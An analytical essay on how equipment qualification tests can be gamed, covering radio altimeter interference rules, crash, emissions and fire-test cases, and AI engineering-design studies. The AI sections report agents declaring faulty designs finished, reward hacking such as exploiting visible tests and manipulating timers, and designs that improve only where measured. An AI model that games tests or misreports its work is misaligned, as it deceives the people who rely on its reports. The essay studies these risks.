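In late 2021 the FAA issued a directive prohibiting certain operations that needed radio altimeters, on the ground that crews could not rely on altimeters exposed to 5G interference. AT&T and Verizon agreed in January 2022 to limit their transmitters around certain airports. During test flights that year, the FAA measured 5G signals stronger than the altimeters then in use could tolerate. It measured only the signals and did not try to observe their effect on an altimeter.

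Airlines then fitted filters or new altimeters to more than 7,500 aircraft. Operators of about 26,500 others could choose restrictions instead. All 21 licence holders in the band have promised to limit their emissions, but only until 1 January 2028.

By August 2025 the FAA had received 659 reports of possible interference and analysed 625 of them. It ruled out every other likely cause in 118 cases, most of which involved wrong height readings or false warnings. The FAA regards the reports as confirmation that the predicted interference occurs. One public commenter on the proposed rule objected that there had been no systemic interference or unsafe behaviour. The reports cannot show how dangerous unrestricted 5G would have been, because they come from a period when the riskiest operations were already protected.

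#### The rule of July 2026

In July 2025, Congress ordered the FCC to auction at least another 100 MHz, this time between 3.98 and 4.2 GHz, next to the band the altimeters use. Data from all five manufacturers showed that no existing civil altimeter could tolerate this. Even 20 MHz of new spectrum would have forced operators to modify or replace more than 45% of the altimeters they had just upgraded.

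The final rule, FAA's *Requirements for Interference-Tolerant Radio Altimeter Systems*, appeared in July 2026 under the same title as the proposal. Its core is an interference tolerance mask, a table giving the strongest interference in each frequency range in which an altimeter must still work. The values are power flux densities, the power arriving per square metre of antenna surface in each megahertz, on a decibel scale relative to one watt. They apply up to 500 feet above the ground:

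| Frequency | Upgraded altimeters already in service | New requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 3980–4100 MHz | −40 | 9.5 |
| 4100–4200 MHz | −67 | 9.5 at the lower end, falling in steps to −34 beside the altimeter band |
| 4200–4400 MHz | −105 | −82 |

In the lowest of these ranges, the new altimeters must tolerate interference almost 90,000 times as strong as the upgraded ones can. Hogestad shows how the FAA relates the value of 9.5 to a real transmitter. The calculation assumes a base station radiating 65 dBm per MHz in the altimeter's polarisation at a distance d of 35 feet, or 10.67 metres, and adds a safety margin of 6 dB:

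65 − 30 − 10 log₁₀(4π) − 20 log₁₀(10.67) + 6 ≈ 9.5

Subtracting 30 converts milliwatts to watts, and the two logarithms account for the signal spreading over a sphere. The distance comes from an existing rule on how much clearance an aircraft needs if an engine fails at take-off.

US airlines, and foreign airlines' aircraft with at least 30 passenger seats or a payload above 7,500 pounds, must comply by 30 December 2030, one day before the new mobile services may start. Other aircraft with radio altimeters have until 31 October 2034. The rule applies in the 48 contiguous states and the District of Columbia. The FAA estimates the total cost at $4.8 billion to $7.1 billion, based on $80,000 to $120,000 per altimeter for aeroplanes and $40,000 for helicopters. Winners of the spectrum auction will fund rebates of $3.8 billion to $5.6 billion for American operators, while foreign operators will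 pay their own costs.

#### Gaps in the new test

The FAA set the mask at the best performance manufacturers could achieve with current technology. After the comment period, Honeywell reported that its own tests showed the proposed value between 4170 and 4180 MHz was not feasible, and the FAA lowered it by 6 dB. The FCC had not assigned that range to high-power services, so the change does not affect compatibility with them. The mask also extends from 3 to 5.6 GHz, well beyond the frequencies in the current auction, to give the altimeters some protection if regulators reassign other nearby bands.

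It sets no requirement above 500 feet. The airline pilots' union, Boeing and others asked for one because an altimeter becomes more sensitive, and so less tolerant of interference, as it climbs. The union cited Turkish Airlines flight 1951, in which a faulty altimeter caused the automation to behave hazardously. The FAA replied that the FCC limits base stations to a height of 450 feet and that their signals weaken with distance. Hogestad adds that the signals weaken faster than the altimeter's tolerance falls. This reasoning is sound for masts on the ground, but it would not cover a future source of interference higher up.

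The tests also apply some stresses separately. The FAA's guidance on showing compliance, *Installation of an Airborne Low-Range Radio Altimeter System*, acknowledges that interference inside and outside the altimeter band will reach the equipment at the same time, but does not require laboratories to test both together. Installers check the altimeter against echoes from real terrain, but need not do so with interference present. However, the FAA recommends running the interference test at the highest operating temperature, and every altimeter must meet the mask in the presence of the others on the same aircraft.

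European studies show how much results can depend on what engineers assume about untested heights. For the 4.1 to 4.2 GHz band, ECC, Europe's committee for electronic communications, reports at least 6 dB of margin in all studies, except for some medium-power base stations when the altimeter is below 200 feet. That exception comes from a study that applied the tolerance at 200 feet to lower heights.

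RTCA is still working on a full replacement for DO-155, intended to make future altimeters robust against existing and planned interference both inside and outside their band (RTCA, 2025). Work began in December 2020, and the expected publication date has moved from December 2022 to March 2027. The FAA will then issue a new approval standard, TSO-C221, and leave TSO-C87a unchanged. Approval under TSO-C87a will therefore still not show whether an altimeter tolerates interference. The FAA recommends using a statement in the aircraft's flight manual to show this.

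In December 2021, RTCA also set up a committee, SC-242, to review existing avionics standards and find other places where new uses of the radio spectrum could cause trouble. It aims to identify them while the new services are still being planned.

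## Would this knowledge help a designer hide a flaw?

The concern about published tests comes down to three sets of conditions. Q is the qualification envelope and S is the service envelope. Let F be the set of conditions in which a particular flaw shows, for instance by making a box crack or stop working. The flaw escapes testing and then does harm only if

F ∩ Q = ∅ and F ∩ S ≠ ∅.

No tested condition triggers a hidden flaw, but at least one condition in service does. A published standard reveals many of the tested conditions. The designer knows the service conditions from the requirements and, having made the design, may also know which conditions trigger the flaw. Someone who knows all three could try to make the flaw appear only under untested conditions.

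The conditions in these sets have to include the equipment's history. When a part wears out after years of heating and cooling, the whole sequence causes the fault, and no single temperature would trigger it.

The logic is sound, but it doesn't show how hard hiding a flaw would be in practice. That depends on how large the untested regime is, who else examines the design, and how much of Q the designer could have worked out without the standard.

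### When more stress means more damage

Much of what goes untested is harmless because many kinds of damage grow with stress. If a box survives two minutes of random vibration at twice the service intensity, engineers can assume without testing that it would also survive two minutes at the service intensity, or at half of it, provided the spectrum has the same shape.

For a flaw of this kind, any condition harsher than one that triggers it will trigger it too. Passing a test therefore rules out the flaw under every condition that is no harsher than the test in any respect. Let ↓Q be the set of all conditions under which the tests rule out the flaw in this way. Within S, such a flaw could then be triggered only in S ∖ ↓Q, the part of S outside ↓Q, which can be much smaller than the untested regime, S ∖ Q.

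The rule helps less when stresses occur together. Suppose a box in service is exposed to vibration up to intensity W and temperatures up to 50 °C, sometimes at the same time. The laboratory shakes it at 2W and 20 °C, then later heats it to 60 °C without vibration. Each test exceeds the service maximum for one stress. But at W/2 and 40 °C, the box is hotter than in the first test and shakes more than in the second, so neither pass shows that it can withstand that combination.

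To bridge the gap, engineers need an assumption about how the stresses combine. A simple one is to add them, so that the box fails if

v/a + (T − 20)/b > 1.

Here v is the vibration intensity, T is the temperature in °C, a is the vibration the box can withstand at 20 °C, and b is the rise in temperature it can withstand at rest. The two passes show that a is at least 2W and b is at least 40. At W and 40 °C, the sum is at most 1/2 + 20/40 = 1, so the box survives. At W and 50 °C, the service maximum for both, the sum could reach 1/2 + 30/40 = 1.25, and the box might fail. Margins that comfortably cover each stress alone may not cover both at once, even when damage follows a rule this simple. This isn't a problem for every product. A satellite box, for example, usually goes through launch at moderate temperatures and vibrates little in orbit.

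Slow processes also remain a gap, because a harsher test cannot always replace a longer one. Effects that do not grow steadily with stress are another gap. Vibration at 1500 Hz is not a harsher version of vibration at 500 Hz, and engineers can infer little about one from a pass at the other, so they excite the whole range. The radio altimeters that met their standard had a similar weakness. They were vulnerable to signals in a neighbouring band, which more power at the tested frequencies would not have revealed.

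Anyone who wanted to exploit these gaps would face a trade-off. Test engineers try hardest to include the conditions that every unit meets in service. Rare conditions are more likely to lie outside Q, but a flaw that depends on one may never do harm. Slow ageing is the main exception, because every unit ages and no laboratory has time to reproduce the process in full. In a large fleet, though, the oldest or most heavily used units will probably fail first, which gives operators some warning about the others.

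### Review, analysis and inspection

A flaw that no test triggers could still be found by people who examine the design by other means. For example, analysts can calculate what happens to a hot box while it vibrates, though this takes some computing time. If A is the set of conditions they examine, the flaw stays hidden only if the conditions that trigger it are outside both Q and A. However, a computer model includes only the physics that someone put into it, and if the supplier also provides the model, the analysis is not independent.

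Inspectors can find a flaw without triggering it by measuring a part or X-raying a joint and comparing it with the drawing. This works well for manufacturing faults but not for faults in the drawing itself. Experienced engineers look for those in the design review, where they ask why each feature is there.

Automated design makes that question harder to answer. *Workshop Summary Report* (Crill and Siegler, 2025), an account of a NASA workshop on new technologies for astrophysics missions, describes topology optimisation, in which software repeatedly removes material that carries little load. The resulting structures are often counterintuitive but very efficient. An odd shape in a conventional design can give a reviewer a reason to look more closely, but it is a much less useful signal when half the structure looks odd.

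The designer also has to predict F accurately enough to keep it outside the tested conditions. This is difficult for physical hardware, because properties such as damping are hard to know in advance and no two units are quite the same. A flaw meant to stay hidden could easily appear on the shaker, or never appear at all.

### Software that recognises a test

A passive physical flaw responds only to the conditions around it. A bracket responds the same way to a given vibration whether a shaker or a rocket produces it, so a laboratory that recreates the right condition will expose the bracket's weakness.

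Software can behave differently in a test than in service, because a program that reads sensors may be able to detect that the equipment is being tested. Some carmakers used such software to pass emissions tests. Each condition in the sets then needs another coordinate, which records whether the equipment is in a laboratory or in service. F can contain a combination of temperature, vibration and voltage in service but exclude the same combination in the laboratory. Harsher tests and more combinations would not expose such a flaw unless they also made the test harder to recognise.

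The distinction matters for most modern equipment, since even a simple power unit may contain a processor. A fixed, published test profile is also more useful to a program that has to recognise a test than to someone designing a bracket. But software leaves evidence that a weak joint does not, because reviewers can read the code, ask which requirement each part serves, and check that the version in service is the one the laboratory tested. This is much harder if the software includes a neural network, because engineers cannot easily work out how it will behave from its numerical weights.

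### What publication adds

Imagine three designers working on the same satellite box. All of them have the customer's requirements, including the vibration that the box will meet in service. One has also read the ECSS testing standard. Another has not read it and knows nothing about testing. The last has not read it either, but has a general knowledge of engineering and of what test laboratories can do. They would expect roughly the following from the random vibration test:

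| | Has the standard | Has only the requirements | Knows how laboratories work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Service maximum + 3 dB | At or above the service maximum | A few decibels above the service maximum |
| Duration | At least 2 minutes per axis | No firm idea | Minutes, since long runs wear out the unit |
| Direction | One axis at a time | Perhaps all at once, as in flight | One axis at a time, since most shakers work that way |
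| Heat and vibration | Separate tests | Perhaps together, as in service | Separate tests, since combined equipment costs more |

If a test standard were secret, a designer who knows how laboratories work would lack the exact figures but still have a good idea of where the gaps are. Most of the large gaps come from limits on cost, time and machinery, which would apply to a secret standard too. No laboratory can run thousands of combinations of stresses, or age a satellite for fifteen years before launch.

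Exact figures help a designer hide a flaw only if F begins close to the edge of Q and the designer knows just as precisely where F begins. The test itself is not that precise, since the ECSS tolerances alone let the intensity of random vibration below 1000 Hz vary by a factor of about 2.5. The hardware's behavior is also uncertain, so a designer who wanted to be sure of passing would have to stay well away from the edge, and approximate knowledge is enough for that. The exact figures are more useful to a designer who wants to save mass and pass with nothing to spare.

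The text of a standard sometimes reveals something that a good engineer could not have guessed from knowing how laboratories work. An engineer had to read the old altimeter standard to learn that it had no requirement for neighbouring frequency bands, and would have to read DO-160 to learn which level it assigns to a given equipment category.

Published test standards add little to what a supplier's own designers know, because the project's documents already give them the test conditions. The designer in the middle column hardly exists in practice, except perhaps as an AI system that a company deliberately gives only the requirements. Even that system has probably learned a good deal about standard tests in training, from textbooks and laboratory guides if not from the standards themselves.

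Publishing the standard affects the overall risk less than it affects the chance of escaping the tests, because a hidden flaw must also survive review and meet the conditions that trigger it in service. Suppose a flaw has a 90% chance of escaping the tests if its designer has the standard and 80% if the designer relies on general knowledge. Suppose it then has a 50% chance of surviving review and a 50% chance of being triggered in service. The chance of harm is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 22.5% with the standard and 20% without it. These figures are invented, but an experiment could replace the 90% and 80% with measured values. Researchers could give some teams the standard and others only the requirements, ask both to list the conditions they expect the laboratory to leave out, and score the lists against the real test plan.

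### How well AI systems can design

In 2025, AI models still failed most realistic design tasks. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Engineering AGI*, introduced EngDesign, a set of 101 tasks in nine fields of engineering, and judged the designs mainly by simulation. OpenAI's o3 did best, passing 34%. In the models they examined, the most common reasons for failure were missing engineering knowledge and broken constraints. On 71 of the tasks, they showed four of the models their scores and the evaluator's logs after each attempt and asked for a better design. After ten rounds, o3 passed almost 60% of these tasks. Ten attempts would have raised the pass rate somewhat even without feedback, but detailed test results evidently help a model pass the test. A supplier gets similar feedback from development tests, though it hardly ever goes through ten rounds of qualification.

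More recent results are mixed. *Frontier-Eng* (2026) gave eight models 47 tasks that required improving a working design within a fixed budget, and the tasks were difficult for all of them. *EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 306 tasks using professional engineering software. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 44.7 out of 100 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.6. On tasks that required improving a design under engineering constraints, 73% of all runs scored zero. A system that fails so often at ordinary design would struggle to place a flaw precisely, although the comparison did not include OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra.

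How the two strongest models failed matters more for qualification than their scores. In 87% of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed runs and 74% of Claude Opus 5's, the model declared faulty work finished. In one run, an agent gave a mounting hole a role that did not match the circuit board, then reported that the design met all requirements. Gao and colleagues found such errors because their checking programs reopened the files and measured the result. A reviewer with only the agent's report could not have told whether a false claim in it was a mistake or a lie.

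Even a check on the product can be too shallow. *SimuVerity* (2026), a benchmark for building simulation models of engineering systems, includes tests to catch models that match a reference but perform poorly as engineering.

### Designing for a known simulation

A recent experiment shows what can happen under untested conditions when an AI redesigns a medical device. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to improve a magnesium stent, a small tube of zigzag struts that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. The agent could change about 1,650 values in the design and run up to 15 simulations. Its goal was to reduce the strain in the bends of the struts, where damage usually begins.

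In its main run, the agent cut the strain score by 32%. The best design met every limit, but some only just, which is expected when the score does not reward spare capacity. Its inner diameter was 0.003 mm above the minimum, and its metal volume was within 0.3% of the maximum.

The simulation covered only the stent's expansion and left out crimping, in which a machine first squeezes the stent onto a balloon. Starostina and colleagues tested an earlier design by the same model in a fuller simulation that the agent had never seen, which included crimping and damage. The strain score fell by 25% in the short simulation and by 14% in the full one, where the most damaged spot had 63% less damage than in the original stent. The two simulations assumed different magnesium alloys, which may explain part of the difference between 25% and 14%.

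The improvement was real, but it had side effects. The new design needed about 16% more force to crimp, and the tips of facing bends touched when the stent was fully crimped. The strain had also spread out, so 8.6% of the metal passed a damage threshold, compared with 7.0% in the original. Nobody had asked the agent to consider crimping, and there is no sign that it meant to make crimping worse. A designer who optimises for the test can leave weaknesses elsewhere by accident. Engineers found these weaknesses by examining conditions that the agent had not used, but they did so only in another simulation and built neither stent.

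The agent also became good at predicting its own results. In the first round, its predictions of the strain score were off by 0.010 to 0.020 (the original design scored 0.160). From the fourth round on, they were off by at most 0.0035, which is accurate enough to design close to a limit on purpose. However, 12 of its 14 predictions were too optimistic, and it was predicting a simulation, which has no loose screws or variation between units.

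Starostina and colleagues also saw designs that improved a number without improving the stent. In a side experiment, they gave the model the same figures but removed the physical explanation. The model moved a link away from a point where artificial supports in the simulation raised the strain, which brought no gain and made the stent shorten 66% more when it expanded. In two other trials, the model made the stent longer, which lowers the percentage of shortening even if the stent shortens by the same amount. The researchers prevented this in the main run by setting the limit in millimetres, and they fixed all the limits before the agent started.

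### An agent with its own pass mark

In *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design*, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) built an agent that designs the floating foundation of a 20-megawatt offshore wind turbine and decides when the design is ready for certification. A language model runs the engineering software, reads the results and changes the design when a calculation fails or a limit is broken. The agent stops when the design meets the structural limits, the optimisation is complete, and an automated reviewer scores it at least 85 out of 100 overall and at least 60 in every category.

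Yu and colleagues calibrated the reviewer on 11 real floating wind projects. To check it, they scored the same projects against written certification rules and found a rank correlation of 0.717 between the two sets of scores. A value of 1 would mean both methods put the projects in the same order. If the figure is based on only 11 pairs of scores, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about 0.2 and 0.9.

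The score alone is also a poor measure of safety. Steel use and cost make up 55% of it, fatigue life makes up 15%, and capacity and ease of construction make up the rest. The separate structural limits therefore have to provide most of the protection against an unsafe design.

The agent's best design scored 91 and used 8.1% less steel per megawatt than a foundation that more than 200 researchers and engineers had developed over two years. Yu and colleagues submitted the agent's design to the China Classification Society, which checks ships and offshore structures against technical rules. The society's experts asked three rounds of questions. The first covered the basis of the design and its stability, the second its strength and fatigue life, and the third its moorings and behaviour in extreme conditions. The society granted approval in principle after further analysis and some changes to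 the design.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the automated reviewer is "a faithful predictor of professional regulatory judgment", but a single success cannot support that. They submitted only their highest-scoring design, so nobody knows whether one with 70 points would also have passed, or whether another with 86 would have failed. The experts' questions also led to changes in a design that the automated reviewer had already accepted.

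An approval in principle is based on documents at the concept stage. No laboratory had tested a physical model of the foundation, and Yu and colleagues say that breaking waves and other extreme local forces ultimately require wave-basin tests or very costly simulations. The study contains no evidence of bad intent, but it shows that an AI system can try to satisfy a stand-in for its examiner and produce a design that the real examiner accepts, at least on paper and with human help.

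Yu and colleagues also record every step, so reviewers can trace any number they question back to the calculation that produced it. This makes a false result easier to find, but it helps less with a missing calculation, because the reviewer first has to notice that nobody examined the condition.

### When AI systems exploit the test

Reward hacking is when an AI system raises its score by exploiting omissions in the measure instead of doing the intended job. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, the research organisation METR has reported cases in which leading models exploited visible tests, used cached answers or manipulated an evaluation timer. The survey also cites a comparison on tasks that required tools, in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited the test in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version trained further with reinforcement learning, in 13.9%. Reinforcement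 learning rewards a model for its results, so it may make exploits more likely, but a comparison of two models from one family is weak evidence.

These cases concern software tasks, where the model can often access the test itself. A model that designs a bracket cannot slow down the shaker in the laboratory, but it has more influence over the test if it also writes the test procedure or sets up the simulation. Starostina and colleagues had six models set up a simulation of a simple bar. The weakest accepted set-ups that ran but measured the wrong thing, and reported success, so the researchers did not let the agent set up the stent simulation.

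### Should AI designs face different tests?

Participants in the March 2025 NASA workshop saw validating AI designs as the main challenge but did not ask for new rules. In their summary, Crill and Siegler call the validation requirements "no different from those applied to conventional, non-AI designs" and rely on NASA's existing practice of verification and test. The summary covers discussions among about 60 specialists and is not NASA policy.

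There is a good case for applying the same rules to designs by AI systems and by people. A shaker tests every box the same way, whoever designed it, and a test that is too weak for an AI system's design is also too weak for a person's. Separate rules would also be hard to enforce, since software will soon do part of the work on most designs.

But the same pass can be weaker evidence for one design than for another. Suppose one design in ten has a serious flaw, and qualification catches 90% of the flaws that arise by accident. Sound designs always pass. After a pass, the chance that the design has a flaw is

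(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%.

If the designer has optimised for the tests, so that the remaining flaws tend to lie outside them and qualification catches only half, the chance of a flaw after a pass is 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. If a designer deliberately places every flaw where no test will trigger it, the chance stays at 10%, and the pass gives the customer no information about flaws. These figures are also invented, but the requirements and the test are the same in all three cases.

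None of the design studies found an AI system placing a flaw on purpose. The stent experiment is evidence for the middle case, in which a design improves where people measure it and gets worse where they don't. Human designers under pressure do this too, so the remedy can be the same whoever made the design. A customer can ask engineers who didn't work on the design to analyse conditions outside the planned tests, as Starostina and colleagues did with crimping.

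Crill and Siegler also mention the option of flying AI-generated designs early on commercial missions or on NASA's Class D missions, where the agency accepts the most risk. A flight exposes equipment to real combinations of stresses without anyone having to list them first, but a short flight would reveal little about slow ageing.

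## What happened when manufacturers knew the test?

Companies have been designing products around known tests for decades, though researchers have only begun to study how AI systems do it. Investigators have reconstructed three cases, from crash, exhaust and fire testing, in enough detail to show what the manufacturers did and, to some extent, what they intended. None of the products was aircraft or space equipment, so what the cases mean for qualification depends on how each company passed its test.

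### Crash tests on the driver's side

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American car insurers, crashes new cars and publishes ratings. It cannot ban a car, but manufacturers want its awards. Since 1995 it has run a frontal test in which 40% of the car's width hits a barrier. By 2012 nearly every model earned the top rating, "good", yet drivers of these cars were still dying in frontal crashes. About a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured them were small overlap crashes, in which only the front corner hits a tree, a pole or another vehicle. These impacts often miss the main beams at the front of the car.

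IIHS therefore added a small overlap test in 2012, in which the car hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph with 25% of its width, on the driver's side. At first, about 10% of the vehicles earned a good rating and 40% a poor one, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). Good results in the older test were evidently poor predictors of performance in a crash that differed mainly in the width of the contact.

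Manufacturers responded quickly. By June 2016, 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating, as IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports. IIHS engineers then ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs, all of which had a good rating for the driver. They compared the intrusion, which is how far the crash pushes the car's structure into the space where people sit:

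| Model | Passenger-side result | Structure, compared with the driver's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Slightly weaker |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Virtually identical, but the driver dummy's head slid between two airbags |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | 10 inches more intrusion; the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off |
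| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | 13 inches more intrusion; the door opened |

The small differences in the Tucson and the CR-V may be ordinary variation between tests. Cars are also naturally a little asymmetrical, since the parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals can brace the driver's footwell. Neither explanation is enough to account for the four models with much more intrusion.

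Engineers could have found the difference by inspection in only two of those four vehicles. With the bumper covers off, they could see that the RAV4 and the Rogue were built differently on the two sides. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical. IIHS thinks their makers probably used a different material or a few extra millimetres of metal on the driver's side, which nobody can see from outside.

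The engineers also ran the older 40% test on the passenger's side of the CR-V and the RAV4, and both did well. Becky Mueller, who led the study, was not surprised. Many models are sold around the world, and countries that drive on the left run the 40% test on that side of the car. IIHS was the only organisation running the small overlap test. The RAV4's passenger side was therefore strong in the 40% test but weak in the small overlap test, which nobody had been running on that side. This is only one model, but the difference is hard to explain unless the tests shaped the structure.

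There is no evidence that the manufacturers deceived anyone. The rating covered the driver's side, and they did not claim more for it. IIHS had encouraged them to start with that side if this let them improve more models sooner, because every car has a driver and many have no front passenger. But more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014, so the untested condition was not rare.

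#### After the passenger's side became a test

IIHS began official passenger-side ratings in 2017 and required a good or acceptable one for its top award for 2018. *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (IIHS, 2017) reports the first results, in which ten cars were rated good, one acceptable and two marginal. IIHS rated no car's structure marginal or poor, although the Mazda 6 had 9 inches of intrusion on the passenger's side and 5 on the driver's. The main remaining problem was the airbags, which left the passenger's head at risk in five cars.

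The next round of small SUVs is a fairer comparison with the SUVs of 2016 than these midsize cars are. In April 2018, FenderBender's *IIHS Rates Five Small SUVs 'Good' After Crash Tests* (2018) reported that five of seven earned a good rating, up from one of seven two years earlier. Ford's Escape was rated poor. Ford had reinforced the Escape's driver's side for the 2017 model year but not the passenger's side, according to The Truth About Cars' *Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2018). By 2023, virtually every vehicle that IIHS tested earned a good rating on both sides.

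The known test also made cars safer. IIHS compared driver deaths with police-reported frontal crashes between 2012 and 2020, adjusting for vehicle type and weight and for who was driving. In a frontal crash, drivers of cars with a good driver-side rating were 12% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor. The reduction was 11% for cars rated acceptable and 5% for those rated marginal.

These figures cover all frontal crashes, because American crash databases do not identify small overlap crashes. Suppose a quarter of the deaths in poor-rated cars happen in small overlap crashes and a better rating helps only in those. A 12% reduction overall would then mean

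0.12 / 0.25 = 48%

fewer deaths in the crashes that the test imitates. The real effect could well be smaller. Good-rated cars tend to be newer and may be safer in other ways, and the adjustments that IIHS lists do not include a car's age. There is no matching figure for passengers, because the seat is so often empty.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

American regulators certify a car's exhaust in a laboratory. The car stands on rollers while a driver follows a published schedule of speeds, and instruments measure the gases. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, Volkswagen fitted some of its diesel cars with software that detected this test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which pollute the air. Under American law, such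 software is an illegal "defeat device".

Volkswagen's software detected the test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed of the car, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. These inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure", according to the EPA's notice of violation, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. During the test, the wheels turn on rollers through a known sequence of speeds and nobody needs to steer, which hardly ever happens on a road.

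#### Three cars on the road

The researchers who exposed the cars set out to measure diesel emissions, not to find a defeat device. Scientists at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had found that diesel cars in Europe emitted on average four to seven times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid West Virginia University about $69,000 to find out how diesel cars performed in the United States, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

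Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, put portable instruments in three cars and drove them on five routes around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. The routes included motorways, city streets and a mountain road. The California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator, also tested two of the cars in its certification laboratory. The report does not name the models, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two with high emissions as Volkswagens. In multiples of the American standard, which was about 0.043 grams per kilometre, the results were:

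| Car | How it removes nitrogen oxides | In the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Volkswagen | A catalyst that stores them and is cleared at intervals | 0.5 | 15 to 35 |
| Second Volkswagen | A catalyst supplied with urea | 0.4 | 5 to 20 |
| Third car | A catalyst supplied with urea | Not tested | At or below 1, but about 10 on the mountain road |

The first Volkswagen emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. Ordinary explanations did not fit well. None of the cars showed a fault code. The laboratory test includes a cold start, which usually raises emissions, whereas the road tests began with warm engines, which should have made emissions lower on the road.

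Thompson and colleagues also drove the second Volkswagen nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. Its emissions averaged six times the standard on the motorway but stayed below it on some flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h, so its equipment could meet the standard on a real road. The third car, which used the same technology, met the standard on most routes.

The study still could not show why the Volkswagens did so badly elsewhere. Urea systems work poorly when the exhaust is too cool, as in slow traffic, and the European measurements suggested that many manufacturers' cars did worse on the road than in the laboratory. Thompson and colleagues warned that their conclusions applied only to these three cars.

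#### How regulators established intent

The EPA and the California Air Resources Board asked Volkswagen to explain. In September 2015, the company admitted that the cars contained defeat devices. According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, it disclosed that three generations of its engines had a second calibration, or set of engine-control values, "intended to run only during certification testing". The EPA issued its first notice on 18 September, sixteen months after the university's report. The notice covered four-cylinder diesels from model years 2009 to 2015, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Yacobucci (2015) reports that nearly half a million vehicles were involved, in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*.

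A calibration that runs only during certification is of no use to the driver, so the software and the admission are good evidence of intent. The road measurements alone were not good evidence of it, because a car merely tuned to the laboratory driving schedule could also have emitted far more on the road.

Driving on the road exposed the cars because it changed all the software's inputs at once, so the researchers did not have to know what those inputs were. Regulators have since added their own on-road and unannounced tests.

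### Insulation for tall buildings

The fire at Grenfell Tower in London in June 2017 killed 72 people. *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024), from the public Grenfell Tower Inquiry, examines how manufacturers had tested and sold the materials on the tower's walls. The flames spread so fast mainly because of the cladding, which was made of aluminium panels with a polyethylene core. The insulation behind the panels contributed, and most of it was RS5000, made by Celotex.

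RS5000 insulation was combustible. English guidance allowed builders to use combustible insulation on a building over 18 metres tall if the complete wall passed a large fire test, BS 8414. In this test, a laboratory builds a section of wall with its insulation, outer panels and cavity barriers, which are meant to stop fire from climbing the gap behind the panels. It then sets a fire at the bottom and measures the temperature higher up. A pass applies only to the wall as tested, so it does not show that the insulation is safe behind other panels.

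Celotex staff understood this. In November 2013 the product manager, Jonathan Roper, listed the company's options in an email. One was to accept that "realistically our product shouldn't be used behind most cladding panels" because it would burn. Roper also believed that a competitor, Kingspan, had tested its insulation behind cement boards and then sold it for use in other kinds of wall. At a meeting a few days later, slides gave the chances of passing with different panels:

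- with aluminium composite panels and better cavity barriers, less than 50%;
- with panels in Europe's second-best class for reaction to fire, 80%;
- with cement particle boards, 90%.

The company chose the middle option, which Roper considered more representative of real buildings than cement boards.

#### Two fire tests

The first test took place in February 2014 at BRE, a British testing organisation. The wall had 100 mm of insulation behind 8 mm panels. BRE stopped the test after 26 of the planned 30 minutes because flames had risen above the top of the rig.

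Celotex then redesigned the wall, using 12 mm panels over most of the surface and narrowing the gaps between them. It also added 6 mm boards of non-combustible magnesium oxide in two places. One was beside the upper temperature sensors, where a reading above 600 °C would have meant failure. The other was at the top of the rig, to help the cavity barriers stop the flames. Celotex covered these boards with 8 mm panels so that the surface would look as continuous as possible. The new wall passed in May 2014.

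Celotex already knew where the sensors were and could build a new wall around them, which the designers of a satellite box could not do. Thicker panels and narrower gaps might have been an improvement if the company had sold the wall in that form. But during the test, Roper told the BRE officer in charge that the magnesium oxide boards were a shame commercially, and the Inquiry took this to mean that nobody would put them in that position in a real building.

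The Inquiry found that this officer knew about the boards, although he denied it. BRE's procedures required staff to compare the rig with its drawings and check the components. But Celotex had not supplied new drawings, and the officer said staff did not normally use the checklists. The Inquiry found no sign that he stood to gain personally. It blamed the laboratory for gradually becoming too close to its customers and caring more about its finances than its independence.

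#### From a test report to a certificate

BRE's report didn't mention the magnesium oxide boards, even though they were visible in one of its photographs. On 14 May 2014, Celotex's senior managers saw slides that listed the boards. Roper testified that he was then asked to make a version of the slides for general business use that left out the boards and the failed test, and the Inquiry believed him.

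Other organisations relied on the incomplete account. Local Authority Building Control (LABC), which represents the council departments that check building plans, issued a certificate in August 2014 implying that RS5000 was generally suitable for buildings over 18 metres. LABC's assessor had drafted the key sentence in Celotex's words before seeing the report that would show which wall had passed. In 2015, a firm of fire engineers, who also hadn't been told about the boards, used the test report to judge four other wall designs on paper and concluded that three would pass.

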